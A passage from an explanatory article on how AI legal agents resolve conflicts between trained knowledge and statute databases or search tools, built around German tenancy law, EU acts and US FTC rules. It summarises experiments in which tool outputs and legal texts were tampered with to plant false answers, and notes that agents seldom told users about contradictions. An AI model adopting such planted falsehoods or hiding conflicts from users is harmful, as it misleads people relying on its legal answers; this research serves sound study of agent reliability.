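# When an AI agent's knowledge of the law conflicts with what its tools report

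## Legal status and how a model and a tool come to disagree about it

A language model learns law from text collected up to some date, and legislatures and courts keep changing the law after that. Developers therefore connect the model to tools such as a statute database, a web search, or a service that tracks what later courts did with a decision. An AI agent is a language model that uses such tools to work through a task in several steps. Sometimes a tool's result contradicts what the model would have answered on its own, for instance by showing that a statute has new wording or that a precedent is no longer binding. The agent then has to work out whether the two really disagree, which one to follow, and what to tell the person who asked.

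### A tenant's email

Section 574b of the German Civil Code governs how a tenant whose landlord has ended the lease can object on grounds of hardship and demand that the lease continue. Before 1 January 2025, the objection had to be in writing, which in German law means a document with a handwritten signature. Since then, "text form" has been enough, meaning a legible declaration on a durable medium that names the person making it, such as an email.

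*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026), a benchmark of German statutory questions, includes a case based on this change. A landlord gives notice on 10 February 2025. The tenant cannot find another flat and objects by email on 20 February. The landlord rejects the objection because no signed letter arrived, which would have been a valid reason eight weeks earlier but no longer is.

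The amendment is one line in the Fourth Bureaucracy Relief Act, a law of 74 articles that Germany's Federal Law Gazette published on 29 October 2024 (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2024). It replaces "schriftlich" (in writing) with "in Textform" (in text form). Most of the Act took effect on the first day of the following quarter, 1 January 2025. The German tenants' association lists the new rule among the changes to tenancy law from that day (Deutscher Mieterbund, 2025).

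If the tenant asks a model whose training data ended in the summer of 2024, the answer will likely be that the email is invalid, probably with a correct explanation of what a handwritten signature is for. A statute database queried at the same time returns the law's new wording.

### Trained knowledge and tools

A model's trained knowledge is what it can answer without looking anything up. It is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and does not change after training stops. The research literature calls it parametric knowledge or parametric memory. The knowledge cutoff is the date after which the training data contains little or nothing. The cutoff is gradual, because people keep writing about a law for years after it passes. Training data that ended in January 2025 would include a few notices of the text-form rule and two decades of guides, template letters and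 forum posts with the old rule.

A tool call is a request, such as a search query or a section number, that the model writes in a fixed format. Software carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then continues. In many systems the model also decides whether to make the call. The OpenAI and Anthropic models that Prior and colleagues ran with web search worked this way, so a model could answer the tenant's question without searching.

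Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, usually leaves less to the model. Software fetches documents for the question and puts both in the prompt. *Trends in Integration of Knowledge and Large Language Models* (2023) describes a common design in which an encoder E turns each document d and the question q into lists of numbers, and the system fetches the documents with the highest similarity score, cos(E(d), E(q)). This formula has no term for the date. The old and new versions of section 574b(1) differ by a couple of words and should score almost the same, so which one reaches the model depends on what the collection holds and whether the builder filters it by date.

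Two tools are specific to law. An amendment record lists which legal texts changed or replaced others, and when each change took effect. A citator lists how later decisions have treated a case, and flags cases that may no longer be good law. The status any tool returns to the agent is the reported status, which can differ from the actual status.

### Kinds of legal status

Legal status is whether a provision or decision has legal force at a given date and place. The main kinds, with an example of each:

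- In force: the text-form rule of section 574b, since 1 January 2025.
- Not yet in force: Article 62 of the same Act, which turns an option for social insurers to look up a tax adviser's power of attorney into a duty. The Bundesgesetzblatt printed it in October 2024, and it takes effect on 1 January 2030.
- Amended: section 574b again. The provision survives, and its old wording no longer governs new objections.
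- Repealed: a regulation of March 1990 on craftsmen's cooperatives, which outlived the East German state that issued it by 34 years until the 2024 Act abolished it.
- Suspended by a court: the US rule that large employers must have staff vaccinated or tested. One appeals court halted it in November 2021, another revived it in December, and the Supreme Court halted it again in January 2022.
- Set aside: Berlin's rent cap, which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court declared void in 2021.
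- Overruled: *Roe v. Wade* (1973), the American abortion precedent, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022.

A label from this list means little without a date. Provisions of the 2024 Act take effect on dates from 1 January 2024, ten months before its publication, to 1 January 2030, so whether the Act is in force depends on the provision and the date. Under its transitional rules, commercial leases that already existed at the start of 2025 stayed under the old requirement of written form until 1 January 2026. If the parties agreed a change to the lease before then, the new rule applied from that agreement. Two commercial leases could therefore be under different versions of the same section in mid-2025.

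The agent needs the as-of date, the date whose law governs the question, which is often not today. In another case from Prior and colleagues, a police officer orders a blood sample from a drunk driver on 3 March 2017 without asking the available judge. The order is unlawful because the exception for traffic offences came into effect only on 24 August 2017. The same order would be lawful if made under the present code of criminal procedure, but later changes to the code do not affect the legality of the original order.

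A law's status can depend on place because legislatures and courts have limited territories. The Berlin rent cap, for example, never applied to a flat in Hamburg. In the United States, a federal appeals court binds the federal trial courts in its region, so a federal provision can be unenforceable in one region and fully effective in another. Legal status also depends on which court has ruled. A German trial judge who thinks a federal statute is unconstitutional cannot strike it down and must refer the question to the Federal Constitutional Court, so the statute's status may be unchanged even if the news reports that "a court found the law unconstitutional".

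### Who can be wrong

Either the model or the tool can be out of date. In the tenant's case the model is out of date and the database is current, and this may well be the most common situation. But a United Nations database holds an English copy of the *German Civil Code*, a translation from the federal government's law site, Gesetze im Internet, that reflects amendments only up to August 2021. An agent whose search finds that copy gets an official-looking text with the old rule. The document server of Germany's parliament has an earlier print of the amending Act (Bundestag, 2024), which has the correct new wording of section 574b but still has placeholders for several dates in the transitional rules.

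| Situation | How it could arise with section 574b | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|
| Model wrong, tool right | The training data ended in mid-2024; the database returns the text-form rule | A disagreement |
| Model right, tool wrong | The training data runs well into 2025; the search returns the 2021 translation | A disagreement |
| Both wrong | The training data ended in mid-2024; the search returns the 2021 translation | Agreement on the old rule |
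| Both right, about different questions | The tenant emailed in December 2024; the model's answer fits that date, and the database returns today's text | A disagreement that goes away once the date is fixed |
| Tool silent | The search fails, or finds nothing on the section | One answer and no check on it |

The right-hand column is the difficulty, because an agent never observes which side is right. It sees only two statements that match or don't, so it can't tell the first two rows of the table apart. A fixed rule such as "always trust the database" gives the right result in one of those rows and the wrong result in the other. Two rates measure this failure. The adoption rate is how often a model's final answer includes false content that a tool returned. The override rate is the same figure for questions the model answers correctly without the tool, so it measures how often the tool made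 things worse. How much weight the model's own answer should get depends partly on the model's calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

The model and the tool may both be wrong and still agree, as in the table, and then no warning appears. They can also be wrong in different ways. If a legislature amends a provision twice, the model may have learned the original text and the database may contain the first amendment, while the second amendment is the law.

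A search that finds no amendment to section 574b is weak evidence that none exists, since the tool may not cover the statute or may no longer be updated. The agent can still answer from trained knowledge, abstain (decline to answer because the evidence does not settle the matter), or answer and escalate (tell the user in the final answer that a doubt remains).

### Three types of knowledge conflict

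A knowledge conflict is a disagreement between a model's trained knowledge and the information supplied to it, or between two supplied sources. Early surveys divided these conflicts into two types. *Trends in Integration of Knowledge and Large Language Models* called conflicts between the model and the retrieved documents internal, and conflicts among the documents external. The three-type division now in general use comes from *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024), which uses "context" to mean everything given to the model when it answers: the user's message, the earlier conversation, retrieved documents and tool results.

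In a context-memory conflict, material in the context contradicts what the model learned in training, as the tenant's email does. Xu and colleagues trace these conflicts mainly to outdated training data and to false information in the context, whether accidental or planted. They add that RAG cannot avoid them, because retrieving a new document does not remove the old rule from the weights.

An inter-context conflict is a conflict between two pieces of supplied material. An agent that retrieves both the current section 574b and the 2021 translation has one, whatever its model learned in training. Many agents also keep notes from earlier sessions and load them into the prompt, which can create more of these conflicts. A note from 2024 that hardship objections need a signed letter would be supplied material too, although developers call such notes "memory". *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM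 Agents* (2026) treats a conflict between an agent's memory and its stored task instructions, or "skills", as a special case of inter-context conflict.

An intra-memory conflict is an inconsistency within a model's trained knowledge, where its answer to a question changes with the wording. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) attributes this mainly to contradictions in the training data and notes that very few studies have looked at it. It deserves more attention in law, because every amended statute leaves both the old and new versions in the record. A model trained on data from 2025 might give the new rule when asked about "section 574b, text form" and the old one when a tenant asks whether an email will do. The agent then has no single trained answer to compare with the tool's. Editing the weights to insert a new fact does not reliably help, since Xu and colleagues report that it can create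 such inconsistencies.

The three types classify conflicts by where the information comes from. They don't show which side is right or whether both sides describe the law on the same date. The blood-sample case would count as a context-memory conflict if a model answered from the 2017 rule and a database returned today's rule, although each statement is true for its date.

The conflicts that researchers study also differ from legal ones. All five context-memory data sets that Xu and colleagues list consist of manufactured contradictions, made by swapping one name for another or having a language model write the opposing text. When a law is amended, the old answer was true for years, genuine documents support it, and it is still the right answer for older facts. Results from these data sets should therefore be applied to law with some caution.

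### Why an agent's error costs more

If a chatbot tells the tenant that the email is invalid, the tenant can ask a lawyer or a tenants' association before doing anything. An agent with authority to act may do so before the tenant has a chance to ask.

Deadlines make this worse. According to the legal publisher Haufe, a tenant whose termination letter mentioned the right to object must object at least two months before the notice period ends. After that, the landlord can refuse to continue the lease solely because the objection is late. If an agent had read the new rule in the Gazette in December 2024, overlooked its start date, and sent the objection by email, the objection would have been invalid. If nobody noticed before the deadline, the tenant could have lost the claim to stay. The opposite mistake, insisting on a signed letter in 2025, costs only postage if the agent still has time to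 send one. If the deadline has passed, it could lead a tenant to give up a valid objection. An agent applying the old rule for a landlord might draft an eviction suit that relies on a losing argument about form.

In another case from Prior and colleagues, an auditor negligently approves false accounts in March 2020 and the company loses 1.2 million euros. The commercial code then capped the auditor's liability at 1 million euros. The cap for companies of this kind is now 1.5 million, so an agent that applied the current cap would overpay the claim by 200,000 euros.

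Advice falls in between, because a person still has to act on it. But someone who sees that an agent has consulted a statute database has less reason to check the answer, and its wording may not suggest that anything is wrong. When Prior and colleagues asked models about recent amendments without tools, the models mostly applied the superseded provision and rarely expressed doubt.

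## What models do when a source contradicts them

A model given the new wording of section 574b may follow it, apply the old rule from its training, or mix the two. Experiments on this behavior, mostly using general-knowledge questions, have produced results that look contradictory. In some, models repeated their trained answer regardless of what the document contained. In others, they passed on almost any plausible falsehood that a search returned. Most of the disagreement comes from differences between the experiments, and legal tasks differ from one another in the same ways.

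### Early experiments with documents

In the first experiments, researchers took a passage that supported the model's answer and swapped the key name, which produced sentences that placed the Washington Monument in London and called London the capital of the USA. Models mostly ignored these passages. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that the clumsy editing was the reason. They asked eight models, including GPT-4, questions without any documents and had each model write out the background to its answer. ChatGPT then wrote a fluent passage supporting a different answer. The researchers checked that each passage supported its answer, and dropped the questions on which a model changed its answer after reading its own background text.

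When a fluent false passage was the only evidence, the models mostly accepted it. One such passage described Néma, a town in Mauritania, as the capital of the Kingdom of France and cited the French government's website. When the models saw two passages, one for each answer, they tended to stay with the answer they had given before, which Xie and colleagues call confirmation bias. This tendency could mislead an agent that retrieves both the current section 574b and the outdated 2021 translation, because if its training data ended in mid-2024, only the translation would agree with what it had learned.

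After a legal amendment, the document is usually right and the model wrong, whereas in many of these tests the model started out right and the document was made up. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) tested models that started out wrong in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*. They asked several models questions from six reading-comprehension collections without documents, kept only the questions that a model got wrong, and then supplied a real document containing the right answer. Llama 2, Mistral and Mixtral models kept their wrong answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases, depending on the model and the collection. The small Llama 2 model gave the right answer 77.0% of the time on average and switched to a new wrong answer 21.3% of the time, so it misread the document much more often than it ignored it.

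Models rarely kept a wrong answer that the document contradicted, but they were more likely to do so if that answer also appeared somewhere in the document. Legal sources often include the old rule. The line of the 2024 Act that changes section 574b contains both the word it removes, "schriftlich", and the words it inserts, and articles about a new rule often start with the old one. If the pattern carries over to law, an agent is safer with a consolidated text that shows only the current wording than with the amending act.

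### The same contradiction in different tasks

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) pointed out in *Task Matters* that nearly all of this work used one task, answering a question from a passage, where a good answer follows the passage. Other tasks are different, since a proofreader should ignore whether a text is true, and a fact-checker should not assume that any of it is.

They therefore kept the facts constant and varied the task. The questions came from collections in which sources disagree and more than one answer is acceptable. For each of six models they found the answer it gave consistently across several wordings of the question, while rejecting the alternative. They then prepared passages that agreed with this answer, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly. If a model attributed the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a boulder, the plausible contradiction was Mars's gravity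 and the absurd one was a dance party. Each model worked with these passages on five tasks:

- copy the sentence that answers the question;
- answer only from the passage;
- answer only from its own knowledge and disregard the passage;
- give both its own answer and the passage's;
- answer from two passages that disagree, with no instruction about which to prefer.

Contradictions hardly affected copying. On the other tasks, they lowered every model's scores, whether the model was told to use its own knowledge or only the passage. GPT-5.2, the strongest model in the set, scored 89.2% on the own-knowledge task when the passage agreed with it, 33.7% when the passage contradicted it plausibly, and 71.8% when the contradiction was absurd. On the passage-only task, it scored about 31 points lower with an absurd passage than with an agreeing one. So it relied on the passage even when told to ignore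 it, and on its training even when told to use only the passage. Stronger wording in the instructions changed the overall scores but did not remove the gaps.

These scores measure whether a model follows instructions more than whether its answers are true. On the own-knowledge task, the "correct" answer is whatever the model said before, and the plausible contradiction is often defensible too. On the passage-only task, a model can fail for a forgivable reason, such as refusing to report that a dance party carved the grooves. But a developer who tells an agent to "answer only from the retrieved documents" is giving it the passage-only task, and Sun and colleagues show that this instruction does not stop models from using their trained knowledge.

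The task without an instruction is the closest to the tenant's question. The model is supposed to report that the two passages disagree and discuss both answers. Its score, F1, falls when it omits a valid answer or adds an invalid one. With a plausible contradiction, the six models scored between 41.2 and 60.9 out of 100. GPT-5.2 scored 59.7, slightly below a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. In law, the right response is often to pick one side, because one of the two texts is not in force on the as-of date. The task tests only the earlier step of noticing and reporting the disagreement.

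Models followed a passage more closely when it came with an explanation of why it contradicted their answer. Repeating the passage worked about as well or better. The remaining errors favoured whichever answer appeared most often in the prompt. A web search for a tenant's question in early 2025 could easily return several old guides and one new one, and the old rule would then appear most often.

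Sun and colleagues also found the effect in models that grade other models. On 50 examples, GPT-4o agreed less with human graders (0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) than the humans agreed with each other (0.90). In one case, a passage recommended motor oil for toothache, and a model repeated the advice as its task required. GPT-4o marked the answer wrong because the advice was harmful. A grader with an old knowledge cutoff might similarly mark down an agent for telling the tenant that an email is enough.

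### When the tool returns something false

All of these experiments put the text into the prompt. An agent decides whether to search, what to ask and whether to ask again, so it could in principle catch an error. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this with 14 models by tampering with the output of three tools.

The web search test used 418 questions from FreshQA, a collection of factual questions sorted by whether the answer never changes, changes slowly or changes fast. The agents wrote their own queries to a real search service, but before they saw the results, another model rewrote the relevant passages to support a fixed wrong answer. The wrong answer was plausible, unrelated or invented. For the question of who is Germany's chancellor, the plausible answer was Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor. The unrelated answer was "11", the right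 answer to another question in the set. The invented answer was a person called Teslan Fengrave.

In the second test, agents had to summarise three named documents and could send each one to a sub-agent, a second model that reports back in five sentences. The researchers either replaced the report's main claim with a false one or added a false claim. One altered report, on the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, said that the Transformer works by convolution instead of attention. The third test was arithmetic with a code executor, a tool that runs short programs. The researchers multiplied or divided every number it returned by a fixed factor, and in half of the problems they also flipped the sign.

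| Tool | False content | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Plausible wrong answer | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Web search | Answer to an unrelated question | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Web search | Invented name or absurd number | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| Sub-agent | Main claim replaced | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Sub-agent | False claim added | 27.3% | 19.9% |
| Code executor | Wrong by a factor of up to 2 | 35.5% | 33.5% |
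| Code executor | Wrong by a factor of 2 to 101 | 24.5% | 22.7% |

The figures are averages over the 14 models. For the override rate, a model counted as knowing an answer if it got the question right without the tool in at least two of three attempts. ClashEval, an earlier benchmark that used documents, also covered questions the model could already answer.

Models varied widely. When search results contained plausible wrong answers, Gemini 3.7 Flash had an adoption rate of 41.1% and an override rate of 21.3%, compared with 83.4% and 76.4% for GPT-5.4 nano. Larger models generally did better, though not with every tool. Letting a model reason at length before answering also helped, lowering the larger Qwen model's search adoption rate from 75.7% to 57.7%.

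Models accepted an invented person as an answer about three times as often as they accepted the number 11. They are apparently more likely to accept a false answer if it is the kind of thing the question asks for. Errors about legal status nearly always meet that condition, because an outdated commencement date is still a date and a superseded version of section 574b still reads like a statute.

Yang and colleagues ran the search test on four frontier models as well, with 90 of the questions.

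| Model | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.0% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 48.9% | 34.9% |

These models did better than the average of the 14, but they still gave up about a third of their correct answers. The sample is too small to rank them. For example, the 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 5's override rate runs from 13.6% to 54.5%. The researchers also ran each question only once without the tool, so a lucky guess counted as knowledge. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which made these models, have since released newer ones.

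Harder tasks did not make the agents more careful. Seven models answered questions about a long text using a sub-agent's reading report in which the researchers had falsified the decisive sentence. The adoption rate was 94.7% and the override rate 91.9%. An agent that sends another agent to read a judgment and report the holding works the same way. In a test where agents had to look up a fact with one tool and then calculate with another, accuracy was over 98% when both results were correct and between 20% and 26% when both were false. Agents rarely told the user about a contradiction, and instructions to verify conflicting results lowered adoption by only about four to ten percentage points.

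### Why adoption alone does not prove a fault

Part of the 68.0% adoption rate reflects appropriate reliance on search. Training data that ends in 2024 can't show who holds an office in 2026, so a model should rely on search results for that. The six models that Yang and colleagues studied most closely answered about 53% of the FreshQA questions correctly on their own and 94.2% with honest search results. A model that rejected every search result would have had an adoption rate of zero but lost all of that gain.

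Models gave some weight to what they knew, but often not enough to reject a false result. They adopted the false result on 56.4% of the search questions whose answers they knew. Since they knew a little over half of the search answers, they must have adopted it on somewhat more than 80% of the rest. The breakdown by type of question fits this. Adoption rose from 59.7% on facts that never change to 66.1% on slowly changing facts and 76.6% on fast-changing ones. It was also much higher for summaries of papers published after the models' cutoffs (55.4%) than for older papers (24.0%).

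The override rate is fairer because it counts only the correct answers that a model gave up. It stayed above one half even for facts that never change. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, and several switched to a monkey called Albert II after reading the altered results. But a high override rate doesn't show that the agent reasoned badly either, because an agent can't tell which of its answers are right. Suppose a model is right on 70% of questions of some kind and a search service on 95%, and that their errors are unrelated. Only the model is right in 3.5% of cases (0.70 × 0.05), and only the search is right in 28.5% (0.30 × 0.95). When just one of them is right, it is the search about eight times out of nine, yet a model that always followed the search would have an override rate of 100%. How bad that is depends on how often the tool is wrong, and in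 the experiment it was always wrong.

The tampering was also unusually thorough. The researchers removed every search result that still contained the right answer but kept the websites' domain names, so however often an agent searched, it found respectable sources that all agreed on the falsehood. Only its trained knowledge could help it catch the error. Sources on the open web seldom agree this completely, but a single statute database that nobody has updated since 2021 will return the same old text however often an agent queries it.

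The clearest faults are those the agent could have caught without outside knowledge. One is naming "11" as the chancellor, and agents accepted unrelated answers like this in 12.6% of cases. Another is in arithmetic, where GPT-5.4 nano solved 93.6% of the problems unaided but still adopted the executor's wrong number on 60.2% of those it could solve. Agents noticed sign errors more often, adopting 14.7% of the wrong numbers with a flipped sign, compared with 56.3% of those that kept their sign.

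### Tool result, user message or document

Yang and colleagues tested whether it matters how false information reaches a model. They gave six models the same kinds of plausible falsehood through their own tool calls, in the user's message ("Here's what I found online"), or under a heading that marked it as context, as a RAG system would present it.

| Content | Tool call: adoption / override | User's message: adoption / override | Document: adoption / override |
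|---|---|---|---|
| Web search results | 75.4% / 66.7% | 77.4% / 71.1% | 82.7% / 78.9% |
| Sub-agent summaries | 39.0% / 26.0% | 36.7% / 25.6% | 37.4% / 27.1% |
| Code executor output | 40.2% / 39.4% | 1.8% / 0.2% | 3.8% / 1.5% |

How a false summary reached the models made almost no difference to how often they adopted it. The route also made little difference on average for search results, although the models adopted them somewhat more often from documents. Gemma-4-31B was an exception, adopting 66.0% of false results from its own searches and 83.7% of those from the user. The route mattered much more for calculations, where the models accepted four in ten wrong numbers from the code executor but almost none from a user or a document.

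The comparison is imperfect because the model with the tool was also instructed to use it, while the model without the tool had only a sum and somebody's claimed result, so it could just do the sum. Still, a test with pasted-in numbers doesn't show that an agent will check its calculator. A legal agent that runs code to compute the last day for a tenant's objection has the same weakness. For questions of legal status, which an agent normally settles by search or lookup, the similar figures suggest that experiments with documents in the prompt provide some evidence about agents with search tools.

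### A test with European legislation

*Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment on law. Its benchmark, LEGAL-LINK-EU, has 1,127 four-option multiple-choice questions based on EUR-Lex, the European Union's official legal database, which records how one act affects another. Each question concerns two acts from between 1953 and 2025, one of which repeals the other, repeals it implicitly, makes it obsolete, corrects it, completes it, extends its validity or extends its application. A language model wrote the questions, and three others checked a sample of 100.

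Each model answered three times: without documents, with the texts of both acts, and with altered versions of those texts. A language model made the altered versions by changing effective dates, exceptions, the scope of a rule or the order of precedence between provisions, so that a careful reader would choose a wrong option. The altered text never stated the wrong answer outright. The prompt stated that the texts might be incomplete or incorrect and that the models could rely on their own knowledge.

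| Model | No documents | Correct documents | Altered documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 43.7% | 79.8% | 17.7% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |
| Mistral-3 14B | 53.4% | 87.3% | 19.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9% | 88.4% | 13.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |

GPT-OSS 120B gained 30 points from correct documents, compared with two on a set of medical exam questions, where it already knew most of the answers. This is a strong reason to give a legal agent a database.

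With altered documents, six of the seven models scored below the 25% expected from random guessing, so those models were choosing the option that the false text supported. GPT-OSS 120B kept at most 13.4 of its original 62.6 points, so the altered text made it lose nearly four in five of its correct answers. Some of those answers had been guesses, since there were only four options. Altering a fifth of the text was enough to lower GPT-OSS 20B's score to 35.7%.

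In one question, Molfetta and colleagues describe two 1983 regulations on fishing quotas and ask which rules governed catches of saithe and herring on 30 December of that year. The newer regulation had replaced the older one for saithe only, and herring stayed under a third regulation. The altered version of the newer regulation put the word "UNIFORM" into the title, added that the regulation "shall be deemed to apply to all fishing voyages", and moved the provisions on herring to a different place. A careful reader of this version would conclude that the newer regulation covered both fish. To avoid that mistake, a model would have had to remember the 1983 herring rules and trust its memory over what looked like the official text.

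The test is weak evidence of whether models can judge a source, because the altered texts gave them almost nothing to judge by. It also doesn't show how often a legal agent will go wrong in practice, because the alterations were adversarial, and real databases are out of date far more often than they are forged. The models could not search, open a second source or look at an amendment record, and they had to pick one of four options. The multiple-choice format can also distort results. On three older sets of legal exam questions, GPT-OSS 120B chose the right option 59.8% of the time on average when it could see only the options and not the question. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. The newer ones that Yang and colleagues tested accepted false information less often, though it was a different kind of falsehood.

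The effect of a coherent wrong text does carry over. The 2021 translation of the German Civil Code is as fluent and official-looking as a forged text would be, and nothing in its version of section 574b(1) suggests that the rule has changed. An agent with only this text has as little reason to doubt it as the models had to doubt the fishing regulation.

Molfetta and colleagues draw two broader conclusions that their figures support less well. They first conclude that larger models defer more to false authority. Llama-3.1 8B did hold up best against altered texts, but it also made the least use of correct ones. A simpler explanation is that models that are better at reading follow any document more closely, true or false. They also conclude that models are more fragile in law than in medicine. This was so for the two GPT-OSS models, which kept more than half of their medical answers under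 altered texts, and to a lesser extent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The other four models did worse on the altered medical texts than on the legal ones.

### Stubborn and credulous at once

Unlike the evidence so far, *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Cheng, Pan and Amiri, 2025) found some models that seem to disregard their tools. The researchers asked seven models the same exam questions twice, many of them in mathematics and science, telling them once to use only internal memory and once to use only tools. The two answers differed on 14.1% of questions for GPT-4o and on 83.2% for a small Llama model tuned for tool use. The researchers then showed each model both of its answers and asked it to resolve the conflict.

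When GPT-4o's own answer was correct and the tool's was wrong, it chose the tool's answer in 41.7% of cases. When the tool was correct and GPT-4o was wrong, it kept its own answer in 41.9%. Three other models, with between 8 and 32 billion parameters, gave up a correct answer for a wrong tool result in at most 0.2% of cases, but rejected correct tool results in 16% to 51%. Relying on memory was reasonable for these models because they used their tools badly, and their answers from memory were right much more often than those obtained with tools. With QwQ, a reasoning model from 2025, memory alone was right on 33.4% of all questions and the tool alone on 5.6%. The exact percentages should be treated with some caution, because the paper defines these biases as conditional probabilities but then discusses them as shares of all answers.

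Cheng and colleagues treat a conflict with a tool as a separate type of knowledge conflict because a model must accept a tool's output as given but can weigh a document. The comparison of tool calls, user messages and documents supports this distinction for calculations but not for searches. It therefore seems safe to treat a tool's contradiction about legal status as an ordinary context-memory conflict.

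GPT-4o was as likely to keep its answer as to abandon it, while the models in the web search test mostly abandoned theirs. One likely reason for the difference is what the model could see when it decided. Cheng and colleagues showed the model its own answer beside the tool's. Xie and colleagues similarly supplied a passage for each side, and Kortukov and colleagues found that models keep their old answer more often if it appears in the document. In the web search test, nothing in the results supported the model's own answer, and in LEGAL-LINK-EU the altered text hid the evidence for the correct one. Models seem to defend an answer mainly when something in the prompt supports it. An agent may therefore behave differently if its developer has it write down what it expects the law to be before it calls the database. This could help it resist an outdated text, but it could equally make it stick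 to a repealed rule.

The results also depend on which questions are counted. Kortukov and colleagues counted only questions that the model got wrong and gave it true documents, whereas the override rate counts only questions that the model got right and is measured by giving it false documents. A model that believed every fluent source would look open-minded in the first experiment and gullible in the second. Most of the models in this research are closer to believing every fluent source than to believing none, which helps the tenant as long as the database is current.

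## Checking whether the two sources answer the same question

When a database contradicts the answer an agent would have given, the agent should first check whether both could be true. People often ask legal questions without giving a date or a place, so "the rule applies" and "the rule does not apply" may both be correct for different dates or places. An agent that skips this check may abandon a correct answer or warn the user about a conflict that doesn't exist.

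The agent should compare the as-of date, the jurisdiction and court, the exact provision and its version, how much of the provision changed, and whether the published text has legal effect. The date comes first because it determines which versions and court rulings matter.

### The as-of date

The as-of date is usually the day something happened, such as the day an auditor signed a report. But two questions about the same event can have different as-of dates.

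On 11 December 2016, a German police officer stopped a woman who was driving after drinking. She agreed to a blood test but kept pulling her arm away because she was afraid of needles. The test went ahead without an order from a judge or prosecutor. At the time, section 81a of the code of criminal procedure required a judge's order unless the suspect consented or waiting would endanger the evidence. An exception for drink-driving took effect on 24 August 2017, between the trial court's judgment in May and the appeal court's decision in November.

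The appeal court in Rostock applied the new version of the law and let the test result stand, without deciding whether the police had broken the old version. Putzke and Putzke explain in *Geltung des Rückwirkungsverbots bei Verfahrensverstößen* that new procedural law applies to pending cases from the day it takes effect unless the legislature provides otherwise, which it had not done here. The constitutional ban on retroactive punishment concerns which acts are crimes, and drink-driving was already a crime.

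Suppose a model answers that the police needed a judge's order for a blood test if the driver did not consent, and a database returns a text under which they needed none. The model's answer applies if the question is whether the officer acted lawfully in December 2016, and the database's text applies if the question is whether the court could use the result in November 2017. An agent has to work out the as-of date from the legal question rather than copy the date of the event. Lawyers may also disagree about which date applies. Putzke and Putzke think the court was right, but they cite others who object that a legislature must authorise a forced blood test before it happens.

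### Jurisdiction and court

In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices unfair competition, adopted a rule against non-competes, contract terms that stop workers from joining or starting a competitor after they leave. The rule banned almost all new non-competes from 4 September 2024. Employers sued, and three federal trial courts reached different decisions. The dates and outcomes come from the court order in FindLaw's *Ryan LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2024) and from the FTC's *Revision of the Negative Option Rule, Withdrawal of the CARS Rule* (2026), an official notice summarizing the litigation.

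| Date in 2024 | Court | Ruling | Whom it protected from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 July | Northern Texas | Temporary block | The company Ryan and four business groups |
| 23 July | Eastern Pennsylvania | Refusal to block | Nobody |
| 15 August | Central Florida | Temporary block | The one company that sued |
| 20 August | Northern Texas | Rule set aside | Everyone in the country |

On 16 August, "a federal court has blocked the rule" and "a federal court has refused to block the rule" were both true. The rule was still due to apply to ATS Tree Services, the company that lost in Pennsylvania, but not to Ryan. Four days later, the Texas judge who had blocked the rule for only five plaintiffs set it aside for everyone in the same case. The FTC had asked her to limit the decision to the plaintiffs, but she refused because setting a regulation aside has nationwide effect under the case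 law of her appeals court. An agent that only notes that "a Texas court ruled against the rule" can't tell these two orders apart, so it needs to record what kind of order the court made and whom it covers.

The two sources may also describe law at different levels of government. The Texas decision did not change state law, and the FTC had counted 46 states that ban or limit non-competes in certain occupations. Law360's *States Curb Healthcare Noncompetes After FTC Ban Fails* reports a wave of new state laws on healthcare workers' non-competes since the decision. If a nurse asks whether a non-compete is enforceable, a model may correctly recall that the United States has no national ban while a search correctly returns a state law that forbids the clause.

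### The provision and its version

Two versions of a rule can have the same name and number. The FTC's Negative Option Rule, which dates from 1973, covers sales in which the seller treats a customer's silence as consent, such as subscriptions that continue until the customer cancels. In November 2024 the FTC published amendments that, among other things, required a simple way to cancel. A federal appeals court struck down the amendments because the FTC had skipped a preliminary analysis that the law required, and the earlier text came back into force. Bloomberg Government's *Trump FTC Moves to Stop Defending Worker Noncompete Rule* gives the date of the decision as 8 July 2025.

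One source can correctly report that a court struck down the Negative Option Rule while another correctly reports that the rule is in force. The first statement is about the 2024 text and the second is about the text before it. Both texts are part 425 of the same title of the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of US federal rules.

Comparing the wording could mislead an agent here. The text now in force requires sellers to give subscribers at least ten days to mail back a form. To a model whose training data ended in early 2025, this would look like an outdated copy, much like the 2021 translation of the German Civil Code, but it has been the law since July 2025. The agent needs to know the dates when each version applied. The title also helps distinguish the versions, because the 2024 amendments renamed the rule to cover "recurring subscriptions" and the FTC has since restored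 the former name, "Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans".

### Partial and full changes

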